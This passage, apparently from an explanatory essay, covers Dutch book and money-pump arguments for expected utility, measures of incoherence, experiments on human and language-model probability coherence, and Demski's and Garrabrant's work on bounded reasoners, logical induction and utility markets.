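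The philosopher Frederic Schick made this objection in 1986, and Armendt's paper is largely a reply to it. Armendt accepts that the value of a combination need not be the sum of the values of its parts, but asks why it would differ when payoffs are in value rather than dollars. The most natural reason is that losses weigh more heavily as they accumulate. But then the agent should also want different odds when the stake on a single bet doubles. An earlier premise of the Dutch book argument is that she does not, on the grounds that what people believe doesn't depend on how much is at stake. Someone who objects for this reason is therefore rejecting the idea that betting odds reflect beliefs, not identifying a fallacy in a later step.

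This reply covers agents who value a combination of bets at less than the sum of the bets' separate values. Armendt admits that it does not cover agents who value the combination at more, such as someone who pays more for a broad insurance policy than for two narrower ones combined, though he thinks convincing examples are hard to find. Even so, the applicant's numbers do not require her to add up her values for the five contracts unless she already evaluates combinations by their expected utility. Broome found a similar circularity in the argument for impartiality.

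### Looking ahead

A dealer might avoid the objection about packages by offering his trades one at a time. An applicant who knew what was coming could stop him by refusing the first. She would lose nothing, since she is indifferent about buying something at exactly what she thinks it is worth. The dealer could improve each of the five trades for her by half a unit and still make 3.5, so that she would have to turn down a trade that looked good on its own. But if she can see the other four trades coming, she has no reason to judge it on its own. Yudkowsky's diner can likewise keep his penny by noticing that the swaps will bring him back to mushrooms.

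In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends each axiom of expected utility theory with a money pump. He agrees that foresight blocks the standard version, but holds that other versions work on agents who look ahead. Foresight does not help the applicant who values taking the post at 85, for example. She pays to postpone the announcement because she foresees that either announcement will leave her worse off by her own estimate.

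An agent might also escape by being resolute, which means making a plan at the start and keeping to it even if she later prefers to do something else. Gustafsson argues against this too. He also notes that agents who obey expected utility theory sometimes need foresight themselves, because a dealer with an infinite series of offers could otherwise exploit them. So needing to look ahead to avoid a loss is not enough to show that an agent's preferences are defective.

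### Must an agent have utilities at all?

The applicant has a price for everything the dealer offers. Yudkowsky's essay claims more generally that a large family of "coherence theorems" supports expected utility, a claim common in writing about advanced AI. The philosopher Elliott Thornley takes this to mean that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies if it can't be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley says no theorem shows that the claim is true.

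Thornley goes through the theorems that people cite. Savage's theorem and Bolker's give conditions under which preferences have a numerical representation, and do not concern dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems restrict an agent's degrees of belief, but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and complete, where complete means that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Money pump arguments have the right sort of conclusion, but they rest on assumptions about how agents choose, so he does not count them as theorems.

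The argument mainly concerns completeness. An agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. An agent who was indifferent between the two would prefer the egg with the dollar, so this agent's preferences are incomplete. If the agent can either take the egg now or go on to choose between the album and the egg less a dollar, they may go on, since they do not prefer the egg to the album. They may then take the egg less a dollar, since they do not prefer the album to that. They end up with something worse than the egg they could have had.

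But his preferences did not force him to do this. Thornley suggests that an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows what offers are coming and can reason backwards from them, this policy protects it from every money pump against incomplete preferences and never requires it to act against a preference. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they do not apply to such an agent either.

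In a reply to *there are no coherence theorems*, a critic said that the theorems exist and clearly concern a kind of coherence, whatever one thinks of their assumptions. He found completeness reasonable and asked for an example of a highly intelligent and economically useful system without it. Another participant suggested a system that copies human values, including their gaps, and one trained to do nothing in unfamiliar situations. Other critics argued that Thornley's policy gradually fills the gaps. A person who follows it and has turned down the egg will from then on choose the album over the egg minus a dollar, as though he preferred the album. If they are right, an agent with a long enough history might be hard to tell from one with complete preferences. Thornley's point would then matter less in practice, but the theorem would still be missing.

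The averaging rule still constrains an agent whose preferences are incomplete. In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) allow people to name one price at which they will buy and a higher one at which they will sell. Suppose the applicant would pay up to 30 for the claim given E, would sell it for 45 or more, and has no view about prices in between. She has no exact utility for taking the post, and the dealer cannot exploit her, because 35 lies between her two prices. If she would pay up to 40, he can sell her the claim at that price and make the other trades as before, and she will lose 0.4 × 5 = 2. Thornley is right that the threat of loss does not oblige her to have a utility for every event, but it does limit the prices she can name.

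### Degrees of incoherence

Demski wanted an agent's expectations not to be "(too easily) exploitable", which suggests that exploitability comes in degrees. De Finetti only divided people into the coherent and the incoherent. Schervish and his co-authors measure how incoherent someone is by dividing the loss that a dealer can guarantee by the size of the bets, and taking the highest figure that any choice of stakes can produce. They divide by the size of the bets because the dealer can double the loss by doubling every bet, even though the prices stay the same.

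Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if A is true, and 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if A is false. Buying both costs $1.20 and returns $1.00, a sure loss of 20 cents. That loss is 10% of the two stakes combined, or 20% of the larger stake, since each stake is the dollar a bet can return. If the dealer varies the stakes at the same odds, he can guarantee the buyer a loss only when the larger stake is less than one and a half times the smaller. The guaranteed loss is greatest, relative to either measure, when the stakes are equal.

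One can also measure a bet by the most the incoherent person could lose on it. If the post provides exactly 80 or exactly 20, the applicant risks 30 on the claim given E, 45 on the called-off bet, 6 on the bet on E, and nothing on the other two claims. She is sure to lose 6 of the 81 at risk, or 7.4%. If she had valued the post at 36, she would be sure to lose 0.4 of the 61.4 at risk in the corresponding trades, or less than 0.7%. On this measure, her small error is much less serious than her large one, as one would hope.

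The measure gives odd results when an outcome is certain. Someone who pays 81 for a claim that is sure to return 80 has 1 at risk and loses all of it, a rate of 100%. Someone who pays 200 for the same claim has 120 at risk and also loses all of it, so the rate is again 100%. Dividing by the stake gives these two people different results, but those results depend on the units used to describe the bet. Schervish and colleagues thought that dividing by the stake had better mathematical properties on balance, but they kept using all their measures.

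The method applies even to people who never state a probability. For example, a statistician who always tests at the 5% level accepts a one in twenty chance of rejecting a true hypothesis. Suppose she is testing whether a quantity is 0 or 1. When her measurements have a standard deviation of 1, she prefers the 5% test to a 10% test, and so acts as though the probability of 0 were at least 0.72. When the standard deviation is 2, she prefers the 5% test to a 1% test, and so acts as though that probability were at most 0.70. Trading on both preferences produces a sure loss at a rate of about 0.024, and choosing the alternative tests more carefully raises the rate to about 0.083.

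*Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) lists arbitrage among the possible applications. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) proposes using rates of incoherence to guide people who are uncertain about logic and mathematics. Such people may be incoherent only because they have not finished calculating, and can become less so just by thinking.

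## Do people and language models keep to the rule?

In experiments, people have offered more for insurance against one cause of death than for insurance against death from any cause, and have judged an event more probable when someone listed the ways it could happen. These errors may come entirely from misjudged probabilities. But people also give a prize more weight when its chance is split into two smaller ones, which misjudged probabilities cannot easily explain. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, have come closer to following the averaging rule as they have become more capable, although the main test of their utilities has several weaknesses.

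### Insuring against part of an event

In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) asked consumers to make hypothetical choices about insurance. People said they would pay more to insure a flight against a crash caused by terrorism than against a crash for any reason. The broader policy covers terrorism and every other cause, so if the buyer's probabilities are coherent, the narrower policy can be worth more to her only if she would prefer her heirs to get nothing after a crash with another cause.

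Under the averaging rule, a terrorist attack can be worse than a crash in general, because a part of an event can be worse than the whole. But the price of an insurance policy should depend on the event's probability times its utility, and these products add up across the parts. Suppose a policy pays 100,000 dollars, and the chance of dying on the flight is one in a million from terrorism and four in a million from anything else. Cover against terrorism is worth 10 cents on average, cover against the other causes 40 cents, and cover against all of them 50 cents.

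Someone could get this wrong in two ways. She might misjudge value, setting her price by how dreadful the insured event is and so using an average where she needs a sum. Or she might misjudge probability, thinking the part more probable than the whole because "terrorism" brings a vivid death to mind and "any reason" does not. Johnson and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in their studies, but we can't tell from a price alone which one produced it. Their examples from insurance markets suggest that people also make such mistakes when they spend real money.

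### Probabilities that grow when an event is spelled out

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, studied probability judgements without any prices. People gave a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", though both describe the same event. Listing the parts of the alternative lowered the probability they gave to the original event.

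Their explanation is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events. Each description has some amount of support, which depends on the evidence that comes to mind, and the judged probability of a hypothesis is its share of the total:

judged probability of H = support for H / (support for H + support for the alternative)

Suppose "natural causes" has a support of 60 and "unnatural causes" has 40, which gives natural causes a probability of 0.6. If someone lists heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and these have supports of 30, 30 and 20, the total support for natural causes rises to 80 and the probability to 80/120, or about 0.67.

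A participant might reasonably take the list as a hint that heart disease is common. To test this, the researchers asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit was clearly not a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. The effect was weaker when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities.

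These experiments show incoherent probabilities but do not test the averaging rule. Still, an agent who uses such probabilities as weights will get the wrong utility. Suppose that listing permanence within a year and permanence later separately raises the job applicant's probabilities for them from 0.10 and 0.15 to 0.15 and 0.20, while her probability for lapsing stays at 0.75. With her utilities of 95, 70 and 20, the weighted sum is 43.25 instead of 35, so the post looks better because she listed the ways it could go well. The weights now add up to 1.10, so the direction of the error depends on where she sets the zero of her utility scale. If she subtracts 100 from every utility, the post looks worse than it should.

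Support theory predicts that people's judged probabilities of an event and its negation add up to one, so their judgements should be consistent when there are only two parts. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues cite earlier work in which such pairs added up to less than one. Their own experiments found totals both above and below one, so correcting people's judgements would sometimes mean scaling them up instead of down. They extended support theory to allow for these totals.

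### One prize in two places

In experiments with gambles, researchers can state the probabilities, which leaves less room for mistaken beliefs. Suppose a gamble pays 10 pounds if someone draws a ticket numbered 1 to 20 out of 100. The researcher could also describe it as paying 10 pounds on tickets 1 to 10 and 10 pounds on tickets 11 to 20. Under the averaging rule, both descriptions have the same utility, because 0.1 × U(10) + 0.1 × U(10) = 0.2 × U(10). But the weight people give a prize depends on how many separate states it appears in, as well as on the total probability of those states, an effect economists call event-splitting.

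Researchers came across the event-splitting effect while testing regret theory, in which the value of a prize depends on what the person would have won in the same state by choosing differently. If the theory is right, rearranging which prizes share a state may change someone's choice even if the odds of each prize stay the same. Experiments seemed to confirm this, but they had not controlled for the number of states in which a prize appeared. Starmer and Sugden (1993), in *Testing for juxtaposition and event-splitting effects*, tested the two influences separately and concluded that event-splitting accounted for most of what looked like regret. Humphrey (1995), in *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects?*, confirmed this in an experiment that gave people complete information in some conditions and incomplete in others.

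A person who feels regret can still obey the averaging rule, because "I win 10 and would have won nothing" and "I win 10 and would have won 30" are different events and may have different utilities. Event-splitting can't be explained this way, because the person wins the same prize and misses the same alternative on ticket 5 as on ticket 15. Mistaken probabilities are not a plausible explanation either, since she is very unlikely to think that two sets of ten tickets contain more than twenty. Of the effects found in people, event-splitting is therefore the closest to a failure of the rule itself.

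Event-splitting may also explain other apparent failures. In experiments by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, people's preferences ran in a circle, like those of the diner choosing pizza toppings. In a later discussion paper, Humphrey describes event-splitting and the framing of the questions as alternative explanations of those results. If event-splitting is the right explanation, the preferences only appeared circular because people valued the same gamble differently when it was presented in a different form. Ramsey thought this inconsistency absurd.

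People who face the same choice twice don't always choose the same way, so some of the disagreement between a person's answers is only carelessness. To account for this, Birnbaum, Schmidt and Schneider (2010), in *Testing Independence Conditions in the Presence of Errors and Splitting Effects*, repeated their choice problems and fitted a model of random error to the answers. They also presented each problem both with the prize in a single state and with the prize split. In this design, a violation counts as genuine only if it exceeds what a person's inconsistency on identical questions would produce.

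### Fitting utilities to a language model

The most direct test on language models is in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, with "A" or "B" as the only allowed answers. They usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, and if a model always answered "A" in either order, they counted it as indifferent between the two outcomes.

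To turn these choices into numbers, they assumed that a model's utility for an outcome varies at random around a mean, following a bell curve. The probability that it chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(mean of x − mean of y) / √(variance of x + variance of y)]

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices.

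The researchers treated uncertain prospects in the same way. Some were lotteries with stated odds, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. Others were events whose probabilities the model had to estimate, such as "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028", which has a part for each possible candidate. Mazeika and colleagues report that the utility of this event roughly equalled the weighted average of the utilities of its parts.

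They measured the average absolute gap between the two sides of the averaging rule for each model and compared it with the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Models with higher scores had smaller gaps. The correlation was about −0.87 for lotteries with stated odds and −0.68 for events without them, so exam scores account for a little under half of the variation in the gaps for those events. The charts plot the average gaps on scales from about 0.3 to 1.0 for the lotteries and 0.2 to 0.8 for the events, while the utilities lie roughly between −3 and 3. If the variances of two options add up to 1, a model chooses the better option 58% of the time when their means differ by 0.2, and 79% of the time when they differ by 0.8. The gaps were therefore large enough to affect choices in the weaker models, and still detectable in the stronger ones.

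### How much the test can show

A small gap is weak evidence of following the rule when the parts have similar utilities. If a model values one candidate's victory at 1.0 and another's at 1.2, any weighted average falls between them, so even a model that ignored the probabilities would come within 0.2 of the right answer. The test is informative only when the parts' utilities are far apart, as with the applicant's 80 and 20.

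The averaging rule depends on the distances between utilities. The fitted distances come from how consistently a model chooses one outcome over another, and they may not be the distances it uses to weigh risks. A model could therefore follow the rule on one scale and show a gap on the scale fitted to its choices. The gap may also shrink with capability partly because weaker models answer more erratically, which makes every estimated utility less reliable.

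Even so, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92% of the choices of GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with about 50% for a program that answered at random. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version also changed little when the researchers translated or reworded the questions, relabelled the options, or surrounded the questions with pages of computer code. The models date from 2024 and earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how large the gaps are in current systems.

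### Testing the probabilities alone

Newer studies leave out utility and check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. The averaging rule covers this as a special case. If an agent assigns a utility of 1 when X is true and 0 when X is false, the utility of any event is the probability of X given that event. The rule then becomes the law of total probability, which requires P(X) to equal the average of its conditional probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of the conditions.

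In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven current models this way. In one type of problem, a model reads reports about a claim along with the track records of the sources. In separate conversations, so that it never sees its other answers, the model estimates the probability that the claim is true, that a certain source is careful, that the claim is true if the source is careful, and that the claim is true if the source is careless. Suppose it gives the source a 0.7 chance of being careful, and the claim a probability of 0.8 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. The claim should then have a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. If the model answers 0.75 when asked directly, the gap is 4 percentage points.

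Potash measured gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. The gap in this example is about 0.20. He left out problems in which the conditional probabilities were close together, which avoided the weakness of the test with the candidates. Like Birnbaum and colleagues, he separated lasting inconsistency from noise. He asked some questions in three wordings and estimated how much of the gap remained in all three.

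| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | 95% interval for persistent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.00 to 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.48 |

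The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it covers only some of the problems and gives more weight to large gaps. For the two most coherent models, the average gap is less than 2 percentage points. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but averaging over different wordings removes most of GLM's and not most of Gemini's.

All seven models did well on the invented problems that stated every number, where the task is a calculation. The largest gaps appeared when the evidence was in words and the claim required several linked claims to all be true. On those problems the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. A gap of 0.80 is the difference between a probability of 50% and one of 69%. The models did not share a bias like the one Tversky and Koehler found in people. Haiku and DeepSeek tended to give higher probabilities when asked directly than their other answers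 implied, and Gemini tended to give lower ones. Longer reasoning did not help. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent ones used between 4,400 and 7,200.

The main comparison uses only 90 problems, and the models ran at different levels of effort. There is also some doubt about what such tests measure. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), which checks the probabilities of two AI systems against the axioms, points out that a language model has no single probability for an answer. Asking the model for a number may give a different result from counting how often it gives each answer, so a mismatch may be between these two ways of measuring the model's beliefs.

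### From averages to choices

An agent with a small average gap can still be exploitable on some problems. DeepSeek's median gap was 0.013, so it was almost exactly coherent on most problems, but it was consistently wrong on a few. A dealer who could find those few would use only them, because his sure profit depends on the gap in the event he picks.

Averages over many people can mislead in the other direction, making a group seem to break the rule when every member obeys it. Suppose one person thinks A has a probability of 0.9 given E, and values "E and A" at 100 and "E and not-A" at 0. Another gives A a probability of 0.1 and has utilities of 20 and 0. They value E at 90 and 2, as the rule requires. Their average utility for E is 46, but their average probability of 0.5 and average utilities of 60 and 0 imply 30, which is 16 lower. The same can happen with a language model if researchers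 average its answers over wordings that lead it to different views.

An agent may have perfectly coherent utilities and still not act on them. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a museum, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models chose that option a little over 60% of the time. In the remaining cases, their answer had a lower fitted utility than another option.

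## Can a reasoner with limited computing power keep to the rule?

An agent with limited memory and time can't make all her utilities obey the averaging rule, because even a few dozen propositions combine into more events than she could check. She can still correct mismatches as she finds them. Demski suggested organising these corrections as a market inside the agent, in which simple programs trade on her probabilities and utilities. He only sketched the idea and admitted that such an agent might put off an important task for ever.

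### Why exact coherence is out of reach

In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz imagines a robot with opinions about just 50 logically independent propositions. These can be true or false in 2^50 (about 1.1 quadrillion) combinations. If the robot's memory held a probability and a utility for every combination, the averaging rule would give the utility of every other event. But its designers would struggle to store that many numbers, and the robot would need a very long time to revise them after each observation.

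The Jeffrey–Bolker framework lets an agent skip these combinations and evaluate only the events she thinks about, but then she has to check that the utility of each event is the weighted average of the utilities of its parts. Each of the 50 propositions can be split in two by each of the other 49, according to whether that other proposition is true. These single splits require 2,450 checks, and each part can be split again, which adds more.

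Designers can reduce the number of probabilities a robot has to store by assuming that some propositions are unconnected. Suppose that warm weather makes open windows and people in the street more likely, but that once the robot knows whether it is warm, an open window is no further evidence about whether people are in the street. The robot then needs five probabilities instead of seven, and the saving is much larger with more propositions. Schwarz says that even drastic simplifications usually leave exact calculation impractical. They also help only if they are roughly true, because a robot that wrongly treats two risks as independent may be badly mistaken even if its probabilities are coherent.

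Coherence also requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows from what she is certain of. Schwarz offers his reader 100 pounds for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that the reader accepts, so the probability axioms require her to be certain of it. The averaging rule then requires her to value saying "181 and 457" as highly as winning the money. Hardly anyone would value it that highly, but only because they can't do the calculation in ten seconds.

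Schwarz adds that an agent can often choose the best act from habit or by following an earlier decision, without calculating. But an agent who does calculate needs some way to deal with any conflicts among the utilities she is using.

### Using a mismatch to revise

Suppose the job applicant assigns a utility of 60 to taking the post. She also assigns 80 to the post becoming permanent and 20 to its lapsing, and she puts the chance of permanence at one in four, so the weighted average is 35. The gap of 25 means that at least one of her numbers is wrong, though she can't tell which from the gap alone. If she has thought carefully about both ways the post could go and has only a vague feeling about the post as a whole, she should lower the 60 to 35. If the 60 comes from long conversations with people who work there, she may have been too gloomy about the post lapsing, and to keep her other numbers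 she would have to raise that utility from 20 to about 53. She could also compromise by lowering the utility of the whole to 47.5 and raising that of each part by 12.5.

Correcting one utility can create a mismatch with others. Perhaps she valued lapsing at 20 because she saw a one-in-four chance of finding another job at once, worth 50, and a three-in-four chance of a long search, worth 10. If she raises lapsing to 32.5, those numbers still average to 20, so she has to revise them too or reconsider the 32.5. She can keep adjusting her utilities this way for as long as she has time, estimating either a whole from its parts or a part from the whole.

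In the discussion under his post, Demski compared this with dynamic programming, a method that calculates the value of a position from the values of the positions it can lead to. For example, a route planner can estimate the driving time from a town to the coast by adding the time to each neighbouring town to that neighbour's current estimate and keeping the shortest total. It does this repeatedly for every town, and the estimates improve because the time from the coast to itself is known to be zero. The applicant knows none of her utilities from the start. If she valued everything at 50, she would have no mismatches to correct and would have learned nothing. Demski accepted that one still needs an account of where the information about utility comes from.

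### A utility that no program can compute

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski uses an example about a button to argue that an agent with limited computing power doesn't need a utility function that a program can compute. Pressing the button once, on any day, is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write a complete history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day of the press and a 0 for every other day. A program that searches for the 1 can report 10 when it finds it, but if the history contains only zeros, the program never finishes, so it never reports −10.

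A cleverer program would do no better. Suppose a program reads a history of all zeros, stops after a million digits and reports a value close to −10. Given a history with a million zeros followed by a 1, it will read the same million digits and report the same value, although the right answer is 10. A program can compute utilities to any desired accuracy only if histories that agree for long enough have nearly equal utilities. If pressing on day t were instead worth 10 × 2^(−t), and never pressing were worth 0, the first ten days would be enough to determine the utility to within 0.01.

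Anyone who thinks utilities belong to worlds and must be computable therefore has to reject Demski's example as a possible preference. One reader thought a simpler description of the world would solve the problem, since all that matters is whether anyone ever presses the button. Demski replied that the agent cannot observe this, only whether someone presses it on a given day. Replying to another reader, he considered adding a first digit to record whether anyone ever presses the button. The descriptions would then include an impossible one, with a 1 for "someone presses it" followed by zeros forever.

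An agent who evaluates events needs only a probability that a press will come, which she revises each day, rather than the utility of a complete history. Suppose she gives "never" a probability of 0.1 and a first press on day t a probability of 0.9 × 2^(−t). The probabilities for the days sum to 0.9, so her expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. After n days without a press, "never" still has 0.1, while all the later days together have 0.9 × 2^(−n), which is about 0.028 after five days. Dividing both by their total, 0.128, gives "never" a probability of 0.78 and a later press 0.22, so her expected utility falls to about −5.6.

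| Days without a press | Probability of a later press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.36 | −2.8 |
| 5 | 0.22 | −5.6 |
| 10 | 0.01 | −9.8 |

Each row is consistent with the next under the averaging rule. At the start, a press on the first day has a probability of 0.45 and is worth 10, and no press that day has a probability of 0.55 and is worth 6.36, so the average is 4.5 + 3.5 = 8. She can keep her expectations coherent with a few lines of arithmetic a day, although no program can compute the underlying utility from a complete history. The declining figures apply to someone watching a button that another person controls. An agent who controlled the button would press it immediately, as Demski noted, because waiting would risk 20 units for no benefit.

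### When the expectation can't be computed either

Vanessa Kosoy reviewed Demski's post for the *2020 Review*, in which LessWrong users reassessed that year's posts, and doubted that the expectations would usually be this easy. In Kosoy's example, someone chooses a program at random by flipping a coin for each digit of its code. A machine runs the program one step a day and presses the button if the program halts (finishes running).

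For any given day, a computer can work out the probability of a press by then, because only a limited number of programs could have halted in so few steps. But the probability that a press ever comes is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, and no program can compute it as accurately as we like. If we call it h, the agent's expected utility is 10h − 10(1 − h) = 20h − 10, so no program can compute that either.

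The reason is that one could use an accurate value of h to work out which short programs halt. One could run all programs side by side until those that had finished accounted for nearly all of h. Any short program still running would never finish, because its probability would push the total above h. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

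Kosoy's example shows that evaluating events instead of worlds does not by itself make utilities computable. In the earlier calculation, the agent started with a probability of 0.1 for "never". Here her beliefs about the machine determine that probability, and she cannot work it out. She can only estimate it and revise the estimate as she learns more, so she may never be exactly coherent.

Kosoy also asked whether anyone needs uncomputable utilities. Demski wanted to cover every preference that a dealer couldn't exploit, in case some human preferences are like the one about the button. But he later admitted that he had added computability to the view he was attacking to make several points at once, and that this had set up a false dichotomy. An agent can have a utility for every world without being able to compute it. The button example therefore doesn't refute everyone who starts from worlds,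 and the case for starting from events doesn't depend on it.

### Logical induction

Demski turned to *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) for a theory of estimates that improve with thought. The theory concerns a reasoner who is unsure of mathematical facts, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, because she hasn't had time to work them out.

The reasoner's probabilities are prices in a market. If she gives a sentence a probability of 0.5, she will buy or sell, for 50 cents, a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. She may change her prices each day, while a separate process slowly proves theorems that settle some of the sentences. The traders are programs that decide each day what to buy and sell at her prices. A trader exploits her if its gains can grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some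 fixed amount. Her prices meet the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits her. A trader is efficient, roughly, if its computing time on day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

Suppose a computation gives one number for each input. The sentences "the output for 7 is 0" and "the output for 7 is 1" cannot both be true, but the reasoner prices them at 0.7 and 0.6. A trader can sell her one share of each for $1.30 and pay out at most $1.00, a sure gain of at least 30 cents. The criterion allows a single mistake like this because the gain is limited. But if she makes the same mistake for inputs 8, 9, 10 and so on, the trader can repeat the sale and gain without limit. Her prices for such pairs must therefore eventually add up to no more than about one, even for inputs on which nobody has yet run the computation.

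This standard is weaker than the Dutch book standard, under which a single sure loss makes an agent incoherent, and a limited reasoner can meet it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter statement of the theory, includes the theorem that for any theorem-proving process, some computable sequence of prices satisfies the criterion. Roughly, the algorithm that computes these prices simulates a growing population of traders with limited budgets, and each day looks for prices at which their combined trades cannot make a significant profit.

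The prices become fully coherent only as time goes to infinity. Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm wastes computing resources and that they have only poor bounds on how quickly its prices improve. They describe it as theoretically interesting but impractical. It also doesn't make decisions, even about which questions to work on next.

### A market in utility

When the reader asked what goes wrong if the sums do not match, Demski answered that he wanted to treat utilities the same way. They would always be somewhat inconsistent, but traders would profit by correcting the inconsistencies. The reader understood how a market could settle on a probability, since an event eventually turns out true or false, but not how it could settle a disagreement about utility.

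Demski suggested letting the traders buy and sell shares of utility, which pay their holder whatever the utility turns out to be. The price of a share is then the agent's expected utility. The price of a claim conditional on an event, like the claims the dealer traded with the job applicant, is the expected utility of that event. Unlike the dealer's profits, the traders' profits help to correct the agent.

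Suppose the market prices the applicant's utility at 50 given that she takes the post, 80 given that it also becomes permanent and 20 given that it lapses, with the probability of permanence at 0.25. The weighted average of the parts is 35, so a trader who notices the gap sells the claim on the whole, buys the claims on the two parts, and buys a called-off bet on permanence. These trades lower the price of the whole and raise the other three prices. The prices might settle at 40, 82, 22 and 0.30, which are consistent because 0.3 × 82 + 0.7 × 22 = 40.

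How much each price moves depends on how much money backs it. In Demski's proposal, the initial distribution of money among the traders represents the agent's starting opinions. Traders who correct inconsistencies well gain money and influence over the agent's prices, while those who are often inconsistent lose both. The market thus gives the applicant a rough way to decide which number to change.

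The traders can correct mismatches even if nobody ever finds out how good the post was, because its utility cancels out of these trades as it did out of the dealer's. Demski said that shares of utility that never pay anything would still have a price, like collector's items, and that the prices would become more coherent over time. But the market would then provide only coherence. Reversing the sign of every utility would leave the prices equally coherent, and no payment would ever show which set was right. If the agent receives rewards, the shares can pay them out in instalments, which connects the prices to something outside the market.

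Even with payments, the agent learns only about what she does. Suppose the market prices taking the post at 10 and staying where she is at 30. The applicant stays, so all bets on the outcome of taking the post lapse. If the post would have been worth 50, the traders who priced it at 10 lose nothing, and their price may stay too low indefinitely. Demski thought the results of chosen acts might still be enough under certain assumptions, which he hoped to set out later. He also suggested that people could give the agent their judgements of acts she had not chosen.

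Kosoy agreed that an agent should be able to evaluate ordinary things like human welfare without first translating them into physics, but was not convinced that logical induction would make this work. Kosoy objected that Demski had not proved that an agent with such a market would behave well. This criticism is fair, since the post covers the market only in a few brief notes and the original theory has no account of decisions. Kosoy preferred the approach in Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which keeps a utility function but replaces ordinary expectations with another kind, and admitted that this approach also has drawbacks.

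### Putting it off for ever

The button is harder to handle if the agent has a reason to wait. Suppose pressing it on day t is worth 10 − 1/t, while never pressing it is still worth −10. Pressing on any day is then worse than pressing on the next, so no plan is best. A critic in the discussion gave this as a reason to avoid such utilities. Demski replied that one could aim to keep the agent's losses within some limit instead of looking for a perfect plan, though he expected this to be harder for utilities than for beliefs.

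An agent with the wrong beliefs may never press the button. Suppose her probabilities are finitely but not countably additive. She can then coherently be certain that she will press it some day, yet give each day a probability of zero. She values waiting at 10 and pressing today at slightly less, so she waits, and she makes the same calculation every day.

Demski conceded that an agent based on logical induction could also procrastinate for ever when delay has real benefits. A trader who bets that she will press the button tomorrow loses if she doesn't, but a trader who bets that she will press it eventually never loses, however many days pass without a press. Logical induction does not guarantee correct beliefs about such questions, including whether a program that is still running will ever halt. Demski compared the agent's belief that she will eventually press the button to a belief in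 nonstandard numbers, which are larger than 1, 2, 3 and every other ordinary number. The usual axioms of arithmetic do not rule such numbers out, and the agent in effect expects to press the button on a day that comes after every ordinary day.

He added that people might strongly object if a system they had built behaved like this, and he counted it as a problem for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want. Since there is no foolproof way to tell whether an agent will procrastinate for ever, he thought people had to use their own judgement to correct it. Someone who saw the agent waiting could tell it to press the button now.

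## What happens to a coherent agent whose probabilities are wrong?

A coherent agent with mistaken probabilities can choose the worst option available without breaking the averaging rule. No dealer can guarantee himself a profit from her, because her probabilities and utilities are consistent with each other. The size of her error in an event's utility depends on how wrong the probability is and on how much better one part of the event is than another. Such errors can build up over a long plan and can lead her to welcome information that makes her choices worse.

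### A chip on the wrong number

The reader who questioned Demski imagined a roulette player who can steer the ball with his mind. The player has put a chip on 6 but believes it is on 9, so he steers the ball to 9 and loses.

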